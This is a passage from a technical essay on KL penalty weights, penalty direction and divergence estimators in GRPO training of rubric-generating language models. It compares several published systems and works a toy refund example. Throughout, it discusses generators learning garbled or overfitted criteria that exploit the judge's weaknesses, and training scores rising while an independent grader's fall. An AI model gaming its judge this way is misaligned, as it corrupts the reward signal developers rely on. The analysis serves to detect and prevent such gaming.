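KL(q\*‖p) ≤ (E_q\*[R] − E_p[R])/β ≤ (R_max − R_min)/β

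In the refund example the fits span 0.50 nats, so the ceiling on the divergence is 0.5 nats at β = 1, 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 25 nats at β = 0.02. The actual divergences of 0.01, 0.64 and 6.8 nats are well below these. For large weights a tighter ceiling applies, (R_max − R_min)²/(8β²), which is 0.03 nats at β = 1. This ceiling holds because the variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared width.

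In EvoLM's derivation, the log-likelihood reward has a range of one nat and β is 1, so the best generator could diverge by at most 1 nat per rubric. The tighter formula lowers this limit to 0.125 nats. A trained rubric has roughly 75 tokens, so even a full nat would allow an average divergence of only 0.013 nats per token.

The actual runs instead used a weight of 0.001, at which the penalty hardly constrains the rubrics. The combined margin and format reward can range from −0.7 to 1.0, and dividing this range of 1.7 by 0.001 gives a divergence ceiling of 1,700 nats. A rubric of 75 garbled tokens, each adding 13.7 nats, would total about 1,030 nats, well under the ceiling. Something else must have kept EvoLM's rubrics readable. The format reward, a judge that responds to plain descriptions, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a run of only 1,000 steps probably all helped.

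### How GRPO changes the effective weight

These calculations compare the penalty with the reward itself, but GRPO first converts rewards to advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation σ. Only the division changes the balance between reward and penalty, because GRPO doesn't divide the penalty by σ. Maximising R/σ − β · KL has the same solution as maximising R − βσ · KL, so the effective weight is about βσ. This is approximate because σ varies between groups and during training.

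In the earlier group of eight criteria, with seven copies of B and one D, the fits have a standard deviation of only 0.07, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.007. That is far below the crossover at 0.037, although 0.1 looked safe in the table. To keep D behind B here, the developer would need a β above 0.53.

The penalty is therefore weakest when the sampled criteria are nearly tied, which is also when differences in reward are most likely to be noise. In an exact tie, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty acts, pulling the generator back towards the prior. EvoLM's training program avoids such updates by discarding any group whose eight samples all receive the same reward and sampling until it has 64 prompts with some variation in reward.

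Shifting or rescaling the reward has no effect under GRPO, so rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of −1 and 1. Adding another reward component can change the penalty's effective weight. For example, if one rubric in a group loses a large format reward, σ rises and the differences in predictive fit shrink relative to the penalty, which raises the penalty's effective weight for the whole group.

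Averaging over tokens doesn't change the balance between the reward and the penalty within a text if both are inside the same average, because both are divided by the text's length. *Think Twice* (2025), which describes a reward model that reasons about an answer in two passes, gives every token in a text the same advantage. *SetGRPO* (2026), a study of how grading errors pass into training updates, writes out the rest of the usual calculation, which averages over the tokens of each text and then over the group. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) trains a generator to write rubrics for individual users. Its objective has one probability ratio and one divergence for each rubric set and divides neither by length, so the balance is the same as when both are divided.

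Averaging the penalty over tokens but not the reward makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward. If a program subtracts β times the mean divergence per token from a reward for the whole text, a β of 0.04 on a 100-token text is equivalent to a β of 0.0004 on the total divergence. Two developers could therefore report the same β for penalties that differ a hundredfold, because one averages the divergence and the other sums it.

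The effect of β also depends on how the divergence is estimated. EvoLM uses KL3, which computes p/q − 1 + ln(q/p) for each sampled token. Its average equals the reverse KL, but it is never negative and usually varies less than the plain log-ratio ln(q/p). However, differentiating KL3 as part of the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, so the same β can penalize an unusual token more or less strongly than it would with the reverse KL gradient.

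### DeepSeek-GRM's search for a weight

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several penalty weights for a model that writes criteria. The paper's main model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, reads a question with one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, writes a critique based on those principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The KL penalty covers the whole output, so it restrains the model's judgments as well as its criteria.

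A preliminary experiment suggested that better principles would lead to better scores. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it had written itself. Keeping only the principles that led to the recorded preference raised this to 68.0%. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered principles, and 77.8% with filtered ones.

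Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM in two stages. The first taught it the output format by fine-tuning it on examples from a larger model, which had made three attempts at each item. They discarded attempts that scored the answers wrongly, and dropped an item entirely if all three attempts were right. For some examples they put the correct verdict in the larger model's prompt, which sometimes led it to cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

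The second stage was GRPO with groups of four. The reward was 1 if the model scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise, with an equivalent rule for questions that had a single answer. Instead of a format reward, Liu and colleagues used a larger KL weight, both to preserve the format and to avoid severe biases between topics.

A penalty weight of 0.08 proved more stable than weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.04. When the weight was too small, the model tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in Reward Bench and the harmlessness questions in RMB, and became biased towards some other topics. The model still improved with the larger weight, as reinforcement learning raised its overall benchmark score from 68.8 to 69.9. A version that wrote no principles scored 67.5.

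With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of four, the advantages of the best and worst outputs differ by at most about 2.3. Treating that difference as the reward range gives a rough ceiling on the divergence of an output containing principles, critiques and scores: 29 nats at β = 0.08 and 230 nats at β = 0.01. A weight of 0.08 is therefore a real constraint, unlike EvoLM's 0.001.

The search provides only limited evidence about readability. The best weight was the largest one tried, so a larger one might have done better. The reported collapse was in performance on certain topics, and a model can fail on those while still writing fluent criteria. The penalty could replace a format reward only because fine-tuning had already taught the model the format. If the reference model had rarely produced valid output, no penalty weight would have preserved the format.

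### Weights in other rubric generators

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty weight to zero. Its generator takes a research question and writes weighted criteria for judging long reports on that question. The table compares its settings with those of three other systems.

| System | β | KL estimator | Format reward |
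|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 0 | none | −1 for invalid output |
| EvoRubric (Guan and colleagues) | 0 | none | −2 for malformed output |
| EvoLM (Li and colleagues) | 0.001 | KL3 | 0.3 for valid output |
| DeepSeek-GRM (Liu and colleagues) | 0.08 | as in standard GRPO | none |

Rubric-ARM uses the same weight as EvoLM. The generator in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* also receives a format reward of 0 or 1, added to its rewards for preferring the right reply and for correctly ranking the dimensions of emotional support.

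In the table, the systems without a KL penalty penalize bad formatting directly, and the system with the largest KL penalty has no format reward. Developers apparently treat KL penalties and format rewards as substitutes, which is reasonable only for keeping output parseable. The four systems also differ in their models, data and judges, so the table doesn't show that one weight is better than another.

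Lv and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a different kind of prior. Given a question and a rubric, a language model rates the rubric's coherence, coverage and relevance from 0 to 4. The total reward adds this rating to a preference reward, which is 1 if the rubric ranks the preferred report higher and −1 if it does not. The rating resembles Christiano's proposal that people should judge the plausibility of a hypothesis directly. It can catch fluent but irrelevant criteria that token probabilities may miss. But the generator is trained to increase the rating, so it can also learn to write poor rubrics that the rating model scores highly.

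Sixteen experts provided the preferences, and at least three compared each pair of reports. The table shows how often rubrics from Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked held-out pairs as the experts did.

| Rubric generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, quality rating only | 61.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, preference reward only | 64.8% |
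| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 65.7% |

The quality rating did not reduce predictive fit, but the apparent gain, from 64.8% to 65.7%, is too small to rely on. It amounts to roughly five pairs in a test set of about 565 and could be due to chance. The rubrics were clearly useful as a training signal. A research agent trained with them scored 49.3 on a report-writing benchmark, compared with 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's rubrics. These tests measure how well the rubrics work as a reward but do not check individual criteria, so they do not show whether people would find unpenalised criteria readable.

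### Research plans without a penalty

The clearest case for dropping the penalty comes from a model that writes research plans rather than criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the model writes a plan for a research goal, and a frozen grader checks it against ten requirements drawn from a published paper. The study compared 200 steps of training with and without a KL penalty, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter grader. Claude-4-Sonnet, which was not used in training, then graded plans for a separate set of goals. The plans met 12.0% of the requirements before training, 23.3% after training with the penalty and 29.7% after training without it.

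The researchers inspected the unpenalised plans and saw no obvious exploitation of the grader. The plans had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. The penalty had apparently been preventing a real improvement, which can happen when the criteria are precise.

Other safeguards served some of the same purpose as the penalty. A plan lost a full point if it exceeded 750 words or lacked the required markers. The researchers also stopped training early. In the run with the larger model, the training grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from Claude's. Plans from late in training contained superfluous details that may have inflated the training grader's scores, and the researchers used the model from step 100. Like a KL penalty, stopping early limits how far a model can move from its starting point, but it doesn't specifically discourage improbable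 wording.

Machine learning experts compared the larger model's plans from before and after training without the penalty, with three experts judging the plans for each of 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time overall, but only 43.7% of the time on whether a plan made clear what to do, how and why, and 36.4% of the time on feasibility. They did not compare penalised plans with unpenalised ones, so the missing penalty may not be the cause. Still, a text can become more useful overall while becoming harder to follow. That may be acceptable in a research plan, but it defeats much of the purpose of a written criterion.

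Another reason for caution in applying this result to criteria is that a rubric generator, unlike the plan writer, writes the scoring instructions that its judge reads. An odd phrase can therefore alter the verdict directly, so removing the penalty is probably riskier. Practice varies even among models that write answers. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, keeps a penalty with a weight of 0.01 and an estimator chosen for low variance.

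### A procedure for choosing the weight

None of these studies reports human ratings of how readable the criteria were at different values of β. Liu and colleagues compared weights by benchmark performance. D'Aliberti and colleagues tried six weights and counted the different solutions that a problem-solving model found. A developer who needs readable criteria therefore has to test how β affects readability with their own generator, judge and data.

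The sweep over the penalty weight β should include zero and then increase by about a factor of three per step, for example from 0.001 to 0.3, with everything else the same. If the best result is at either end, as in DeepSeek-GRM, the developer should extend the range. The training program should record the standard deviation of rewards within each group, σ, because βσ is easier to compare between systems than β.

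For each weight, the developer then measures predictive fit on pairs not used in training and plots it against the total divergence from the original prior. Noise in the judge can make a gain look larger than it is. Liu and Wang obtained a 1.0-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning, but it shrank to 0.3 points (from 73.5% to 73.8%) when they averaged five judgments per answer. Scoring each answer several times is worthwhile before accepting more divergence for a small gain in fit.

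A sudden jump in the curve can have more than one cause. In the refund example, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 raises the divergence from 1.4 to 4.9 nats because the generator switches from readable criteria to D. In a real system, a jump could also mean that the generator has found useful criteria of a kind that is rare under the prior. The plot looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read the criteria on both sides of the jump.

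Readers should try to apply criteria sampled at every weight, in random order and without knowing which weight produced each one. Sixty criteria sampled from the refund generator at each weight would include about one copy of D at β = 0.1, nine at β = 0.05 and 45 at β = 0.03. Readers should also compare each rubric with the question's explicit requirements, since a generator can omit them without writing anything odd. In Liu and Wang's system, reinforcement learning reduced hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, from 66.1% to 52.5% of criteria on prompts with explicit instructions.

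The last test uses a second judge, preferably from a different model family. Suppose that in the refund example this judge agrees with the training judge about A, B and C but finds D meaningless and gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.5.

| β | Training judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

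The second judge's fit peaks near β = 0.08 and then falls, while the training judge's fit keeps rising. The developer should choose a weight near that peak if readers also understand the criteria it produces. If the two judges differ at every weight, including on rubrics from the untrained generator, they probably interpret ordinary criteria differently, and changing β will not fix that.

If the criteria will be used to train a chatbot, the developer should also train one with each of the few most promising settings. Accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to how well the chatbot will perform, even when comparing versions of one system. When Li and colleagues gave EvoLM a 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 46.0% to 61.6%, but the chatbot's average score fell from 69.3% to 66.5%.

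## Which way the penalty points

Swapping the two distributions in a KL penalty changes which criteria remain after training. The optimal generators described so far all had a reverse penalty, KL(q‖p), which penalises text that is improbable under the prior. A forward penalty, KL(p‖q), penalises the generator for giving low probability to text that is likely under the prior. In the refund example, the forward penalty keeps more of the prior's criteria but protects much less against the garbled string. Developers can also apply a forward penalty by accident if their programs differentiate the KL3 estimator.

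### The best generator under forward KL

With a forward penalty, the generator maximises E_q[R(c)] − β·KL(p‖q). Only part of the divergence depends on q, so this is the same as maximising

Σ q(c) · R(c) + β · Σ p(c) · log q(c)

The probabilities must sum to one, so any probability added to one criterion has to come from another. At the optimum no such transfer helps, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same amount, λ, on every criterion. Differentiating with respect to q(c) gives R(c) + β·p(c)/q(c) = λ, and therefore

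q(c) = β · p(c) / (λ − R(c))

λ must be larger than the highest fit, because otherwise the formula would give a negative or infinite probability. As λ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value makes them sum to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the same formula for language models in general.

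In the refund example at β = 0.1, λ exceeds D's fit by only 0.000144. D's share is therefore 0.1 · 0.001/0.000144, or 69%, which is large despite D's prior of 0.001 because the denominator is also small. The table compares the two directions at several weights, with B and C added together.

| β | A, reverse | A, forward | B and C, reverse | B and C, forward | D, reverse | D, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
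| 1 | 53% | 53% | 47% | 47% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.34 | 39% | 39% | 61% | 59% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 24% | 73% | 37% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 12% | 90% | 19% | 1.9% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 6% | 85% | 9% | 15% | 85% |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 2% | 0.9% | 4% | 99% | 94% |

At β = 1, the direction of the penalty hardly matters because both penalties keep the generator close to the prior. Between β = 0.34 and β = 0.1, D dominates under the forward penalty, while the reverse penalty still favours B and C. At β = 0.02, both penalties fail, though the forward generator writes D slightly less often than the reverse one because it must keep some probability on everything the prior would write.

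Under reverse KL at β = 1, the likelihoods of separate preference pairs multiply, as they should for independent evidence. The forward KL optimum is not a Bayesian posterior, because its formula divides by a difference in fit. Adding a second pair therefore does not multiply each criterion's probability by another likelihood.

### Why an improbable string can win

Suppose a generator samples from the prior half the time and writes a garbled string the other half. Its forward divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however improbable the string is, because the generator halves the probability of each of the prior's criteria and the string adds almost nothing to the average. The reverse divergence depends heavily on the string's prior probability. It is 2.8 nats for D, which has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and about 40 nats for a string whose log prior probability is 80 nats below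 B's.

This matters because D's prior is unrealistically high. Under reverse KL, a realistic garbled string has a negligible share at every weight in the table. Under forward KL at β = 0.1, it still gets 69%. The reason is that λ cannot fall below the string's fit, which limits how much probability the other criteria can hold:

β · [0.600/0.501 + 0.399/0.213] = 3.07 · β

The denominators are the gaps in fit between the string and the readable criteria. At β = 0.1, the readable criteria can hold at most 31% of the probability, and the string gets the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal generator may still write the best-scoring text even when the prior gives that text a probability of exactly zero. A reverse penalty would be infinite for such text.

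The forward penalty has a sharp threshold at a weight of 1/3.07, or about 0.33. Above it, the readable criteria can hold all the probability, and a realistic garbled string almost disappears. With a reverse penalty, the developer could lower β to 0.01 and get B about 75% of the time and C about 25%, with practically no A and no garbled text, but with a forward penalty, they have to stop near 0.33, where the generator still writes the vague criterion A about 39% of the time.

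A real training run may never reach these optima. A generator that starts as a copy of the prior would never sample a whole string that improbable. But it writes one token at a time, so training could still build up garbled text gradually if each odd token raised the reward.

### The two directions at an equal share of garbled text

A given β means different things in the two directions, so comparing them at the same weight can mislead. Another option is to compare them at weights where both generators write the original D equally often.

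| | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| A, "answers the question directly" | 8% | 39% |
| B, "states the refund deadline" | 68% | 44% |
| C, "gives a source for each figure" | 22% | 15% |
| D, the garbled string | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Average fit | −0.24 | −0.33 |

Copying the prior would give an average fit of −0.40. The reverse generator improves on this by 0.15 nats and the forward generator by 0.06, so keeping D equally rare with the forward penalty loses more than half of the improvement. Most of the loss comes from A, which the forward penalty retains because A is so likely under the prior.

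Keeping A could still be sensible, because the example has only one recorded choice, and a broad criterion that hardly helps explain it might explain others that the developer hasn't collected. The forward penalty helps preserve criteria that are common under the prior, which is most useful when the preference data cover few kinds of question and those common criteria are good.

B stays about three times as probable as C at every weight under both forward and reverse KL. In the forward formula, this is because B and C fit equally well and so have equal denominators. A useful criterion that has low probability under the prior therefore stays rare compared with an equally predictive one that has high probability under it.

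### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Textbooks usually call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a region of high probability. The terms describe the result of fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If the target has two peaks and the fitted distribution is a single bell curve, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. On this account, a developer who wants varied criteria should choose forward KL.

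GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't carry over to a KL penalty. First, a bell curve behaves this way because it can't match two peaks. If a model is flexible enough to match both, the two divergences reach zero at the same distribution. Second, the target of a penalised objective combines the prior, the reward and β, rather than being the prior itself, and its shape depends partly on the direction of the penalty.

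*Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book gives the usual pairing of KL directions with training methods: reinforcement learning with a reverse penalty minimises a reverse KL to the tilted prior, while supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to the source of its examples. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that using a forward penalty does not turn reinforcement learning into forward-KL fitting. Except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward, the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

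They conclude that variety depends mainly on β and on how differences in reward compare with differences in prior probability. If two texts have the same prior and one has a reward 0.1 higher, a reverse penalty with β = 0.001 makes that text about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. In one of their tests, a 3-billion-parameter model had to write either 1 or 2 at random, and both answers earned full reward. In all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty, the model settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the initial model had favoured.

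Papers can disagree about whether a penalty prevents mode collapse because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a reverse penalty gives every output a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. In the refund example at β = 0.02, the reverse generator writes A about once in 120 million attempts, which satisfies the first definition but is too rare to show up in practice when sampling criteria.

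The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues is convincing about the optimum, and the refund table supports it, since the forward penalty produces either the most varied generator or one that mostly writes D, depending on β. The argument is less informative about training that stops before the optimum. A generator can still lose a criterion that the target includes through chance in sampling, and the two directions of the penalty may differ in how well they restore it.

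### Rewards that raise rare outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a way to make all good outputs equally common. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold and picks the output above it that the prior finds most probable, z. Every other output y above the threshold then receives the reward

R(z) + β · [log p(z) − log p(y)]

The added term exactly offsets y's lower prior probability, so under reverse KL y ends up as probable as z. In a test on creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer with a forward penalty and 4.14 with a reverse penalty. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 with GRPO. MARA also raised scores from a reward model not used in training, but a measure of how much answers differed in meaning fell below its level before training.

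For criteria, this removes the protection the penalty is meant to provide. With a threshold of −0.25 in the refund example, B, C and D all qualify. At β = 0.1, MARA would raise C from 22% to 32%, but also D from 1.9% to 32%. MARA treats a low prior probability as an accident to correct. This is right for C but wrong for D, and the reward does not distinguish them. A developer could use MARA only after a separate check, such as a human reading, had removed the unreadable criteria above the threshold.

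*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, a cause the KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a penalty the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the reward were the judge's probability of the recorded choice, the model would produce A 19% of the time, B and C 25% each, and D 31%. Adding a KL penalty would pull these shares back towards the prior, but the developer would again have to rely on that pull to suppress D.

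### Experiments with reasoning models

Most of the evidence for forward KL comes from models that solve problems. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and write database queries. They measured Pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning often raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@k, because the model settles on one way of solving each problem.

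The method samples answers from the initial model and divides the questions into those that model almost always solves and the rest. On the harder questions, the model trains on reward alone, with no KL penalty. On the easier ones, it trains on stored correct answers from the initial model, with a loss that approximates the forward KL. A second version uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

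The forward version kept several styles of solution, while a reverse penalty left only one. Both new versions beat GRPO on Pass@1 and Pass@k. Models trained with a reverse penalty, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

The comparison changes more than the penalty's direction, however. An ordinary reverse penalty covers everything the model writes, whereas this forward penalty covers only program-verified correct answers to questions the model has mastered. Some of the benefit may come from rehearsing good answers and leaving the hard questions unpenalized. A developer could similarly store criteria that the frozen prior wrote and the judge applied successfully. Rehearsing them would help the generator keep writing a variety of readable criteria. But on the remaining questions, the generator would train only on predictive fit,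 so nothing would discourage garbled criteria.

JS divergence has a related weakness. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so at β = 0.1 it can lower the objective by at most 0.07. A generator that always wrote D would score at least −0.08 in the refund example. Any mixture of A, B and C scores at most −0.22, so the readable criteria score below D even with the maximum penalty on D.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, are more pessimistic about divergence penalties of any kind. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together, and find that these groups roughly match methods a person would recognise. Qwen and Phi models trained with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a JS penalty, improved for a while on a set of competition mathematics problems and then abruptly lost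 accuracy.

One of their theorems, which covers KL and JS penalties, explains why a fixed penalty can fail. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimal model puts nearly all its probability on the best one. The forward formula above gives a simple version of this result: if the best criterion leads every other by at least Δ in reward, the others together hold at most β/Δ of the probability. A large enough lead therefore concentrates the probability on the best criterion under forward KL too, but the lead must be larger than under reverse KL. For example, if the prior gives the best criterion a probability of 0.25 and every other criterion trails it by exactly Δ, the best one reaches 99% when Δ is about 5.7 times β under reverse KL and about 75 times β under forward KL.

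Huang and colleagues keep the model from losing strategies by prompting for them directly. A second language model lists several methods for each training question, the trained model attempts each one, and an extra term stops any single method from dominating. Similarly, one could prompt a rubric generator for criteria on several named topics, such as deadlines, sources and tone, instead of relying on the penalty to preserve that range.

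### Three estimators of the same divergence

For each token that the generator samples, let w = p/q be the ratio of the prior's probability to the generator's, given the same preceding text. Three estimators of the divergence are common, including k3, which EvoLM calls KL3:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = (log w)²/2
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 over the generator's samples is the reverse KL by definition. The average of k3 is also the reverse KL, because w averages to one when the prior and the generator can produce the same tokens: Σ q · (p/q) = Σ p = 1. The average of k2 is close to the reverse KL only when q and p are close.

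Training uses the estimator's gradient, which shows how the number changes as the generator's parameters change. The true divergence changes for two reasons: each token's value of log(q/p) changes, and so does the frequency with which the generator samples each token. A program that differentiates an estimate on tokens it has already sampled captures only the first change. In k3, the derivative of w is −w · ∇log q, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters, so

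∇k3 = −w · ∇log q + ∇log q

Averaging the second term over q gives Σ q · ∇log q = Σ ∇q. This is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. In the first term, q cancels:

−Σ q · (p/q) · ∇log q = −Σ p · ∇log q = ∇KL(p‖q)

The last step holds because the frozen prior contributes nothing to the gradient. So k3 equals the reverse KL on average, but differentiating it trains the generator with the gradient of the forward KL.

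The same steps give the gradients of the other estimators. The gradient of k1 is ∇log q, which averages to zero, so using k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k2 is log(q/p) · ∇log q, whose average is exactly the reverse KL gradient, even though the average of k2 itself is not the reverse KL.

In the two-criterion example from the start, the prior writes "is concise" 90% of the time and "gives a source" 10% of the time, while the generator writes each one 50% of the time. For simplicity, we treat each criterion as a single token. The last column gives the gradient with respect to the generator's log-odds of writing "is concise", and a negative value means training will raise those odds.

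| | "is concise" | "gives a source" | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | −0.549 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | −0.400 |
| Exact reverse KL | | | 0.511 | −0.549 |
| Exact forward KL | | | 0.368 | −0.400 |

### When the result for k3 holds

The derivation assumes that the program puts k3 in the loss and differentiates it. Some programs instead subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a constant, which the reinforcement-learning update multiplies by the gradient of the text's log-probability. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that with k1 this gives the correct reverse KL gradient for the whole text.

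For a single token, the extra w in k3 adds Σ p · ∇log q to the gradient, which is the forward KL gradient with its sign reversed. The update therefore reduces the reverse KL minus the forward KL, which wrongly rewards the generator for dropping what the prior would write.

The samples must also come from the version of the generator that the program is updating, without truncating unlikely tokens. If the program makes several updates on one batch, only the first meets this condition. For later updates, the program needs to reweight each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Shah and colleagues note that GRPO leaves this ratio out of its KL term.

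Finally, the result applies one token at a time. The program compares the two next-token distributions after text that the generator wrote, while the forward KL between whole criteria would use text that the prior wrote. If the generator stops beginning criteria with "gives", the penalty no longer covers what the prior would have written after that word. It can still raise the probability of the word itself, but only when the generator samples it. Suppose "gives" has a probability of 0.1 under the prior and 0.0001 under the generator. It then appears about once in 10,000 samples, with a weight w of 1,000. The updates are correct on average, but those that restore "gives" are rare and very large, and a run with eight samples per question might go a long time without one.

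Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, point out another difference between penalties on tokens and on whole texts. With a whole-text penalty, each token is penalized for the divergence of everything that follows it, but with a per-token penalty it is not. When an ordinary opening usually leads to a garbled ending, the per-token penalty therefore affects only the garbled tokens, not the opening.

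The same paper corrects k3's gradient by multiplying k3 by q divided by a frozen copy of q. This ratio always equals one, so k3's value stays the same, but the ratio's derivative adds the missing effect of changes in q on how often each token is sampled. The average gradient then matches that of the per-token reverse KL.

### Which estimator trains better

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with fresh samples, trying penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every weight, as expected from the reversed sign. Putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable. The two stable choices were k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, and k1 in the reward.

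Of these two, k1 in the reward did better. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's scores averaged 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions outside the training topic than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues recommend the unbiased version as the default.

Zhang and Ba's experiments favour the other direction, forward KL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving average of the model's own recent weights as the reference. They computed the divergence over the 32 most likely tokens at each position, rather than from a single sampled token, and estimated the remainder by sampling. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Forward KL also kept the model's next-token choices more varied for most of training. Adding a term that spreads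 probability to less likely tokens raised accuracy with reverse KL to 42.5%, which suggests that the reverse version had mainly lacked variety.

The two studies test different contrasts. Shah and colleagues compared a whole-text reverse penalty with a per-token forward one, both against a fixed reference. Zhang and Ba compared two per-token penalties against a moving reference, which allows gradual drift. Their tasks also have answers that a program can check, so a strange phrase can't raise the reward by influencing a judge, and extra variety mostly helps the model find more correct answers. A rubric generator, however, can use that variety to find the judge's weaknesses.

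### Rubric generators trained with GRPO

These results affect how to interpret the published penalty weights. DeepSeek-GRM uses the standard GRPO penalty, and EvoLM uses k3. If their code differentiates k3 in the loss, as GRPO normally does, the penalty acts as a per-token forward KL on fresh samples. The tilted prior is then no longer the exact optimum, and EvoLM's training differs from the evidence lower bound in the direction of the KL as well as in weight and reward.

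How much this matters depends on β. Suppose a garbled token has a prior probability of one in a million at some position, and writing it raises the generator's advantage by a fixed amount g compared with any other token. Training settles where the push from the reward equals the push from the penalty. Under per-token forward KL, the token stays rare if g is less than β. If g is greater than β, the token's probability approaches 1 − β/g, almost regardless of its prior. Under reverse KL, its odds are its prior odds multiplied by exp(g/β).

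| Penalty weight | Advantage at which the token reaches 50%, forward | The same, reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (DeepSeek-GRM) | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 (EvoLM) | 0.002 | 0.014 |

At EvoLM's weight, neither penalty would have much effect, so correcting the direction alone would probably change little. At DeepSeek-GRM's weight, the gain needed for the garbled token to reach half the samples would be about seven times larger under the reverse penalty than under the other penalty. A developer who relies on the KL penalty for readability should therefore use the reverse gradient, by putting k2 in the loss, applying Zhang and Ba's correction to k3, or subtracting k1 from the reward.

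The last option also changes the effective weight. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward before GRPO standardises the result, GRPO divides both by the same standard deviation, so β sets the balance between them instead of βσ. A value of β tuned for one arrangement will not suit the other.

A developer who also wants to preserve the prior's range can add a small forward penalty and compute it over the prior's most likely tokens, as Zhang and Ba do. Those tokens include ones the generator has stopped sampling, so the penalty can restore them without their being sampled first.

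Measuring both divergences is worthwhile whichever penalty the program trains on. The average of k3 on fresh samples is still a valid estimate of the reverse KL. For the forward KL, the developer can sample criteria once from the frozen prior, store them, and average log p(c) − log q(c) as training proceeds. The two measurements detect different problems. In the refund example at β = 0.1, the generator trained with forward KL writes the garbled string D 69% of the time. Its forward divergence is 1.3 nats, compared with 0.9 for the generator trained with reverse KL. Its reverse divergence is 4.2 nats, compared with 0.6, so only the reverse measurement shows the garbled string clearly.

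## How the generator is fitted and how many criteria it recovers

A reverse penalty toward the prior gives the generator a target distribution, p\*, which is the prior reweighted by predictive fit. In the refund example at β = 0.1, p\* is 8% A, 68% B, 22% C and 1.9% D, the garbled string. Training moves the generator toward p\* by reducing the divergence between them, which can be measured in either direction. The direction affects which criteria the generator still produces when it can't match p\* exactly.

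### Two ways to fit one posterior

Reinforcement learning on the generator's own samples, with a reverse penalty, minimises KL(q‖p\*). The alternative is maximum likelihood: draw criteria from p\* and fine-tune the generator to make them more probable. The average log-probability of those draws is

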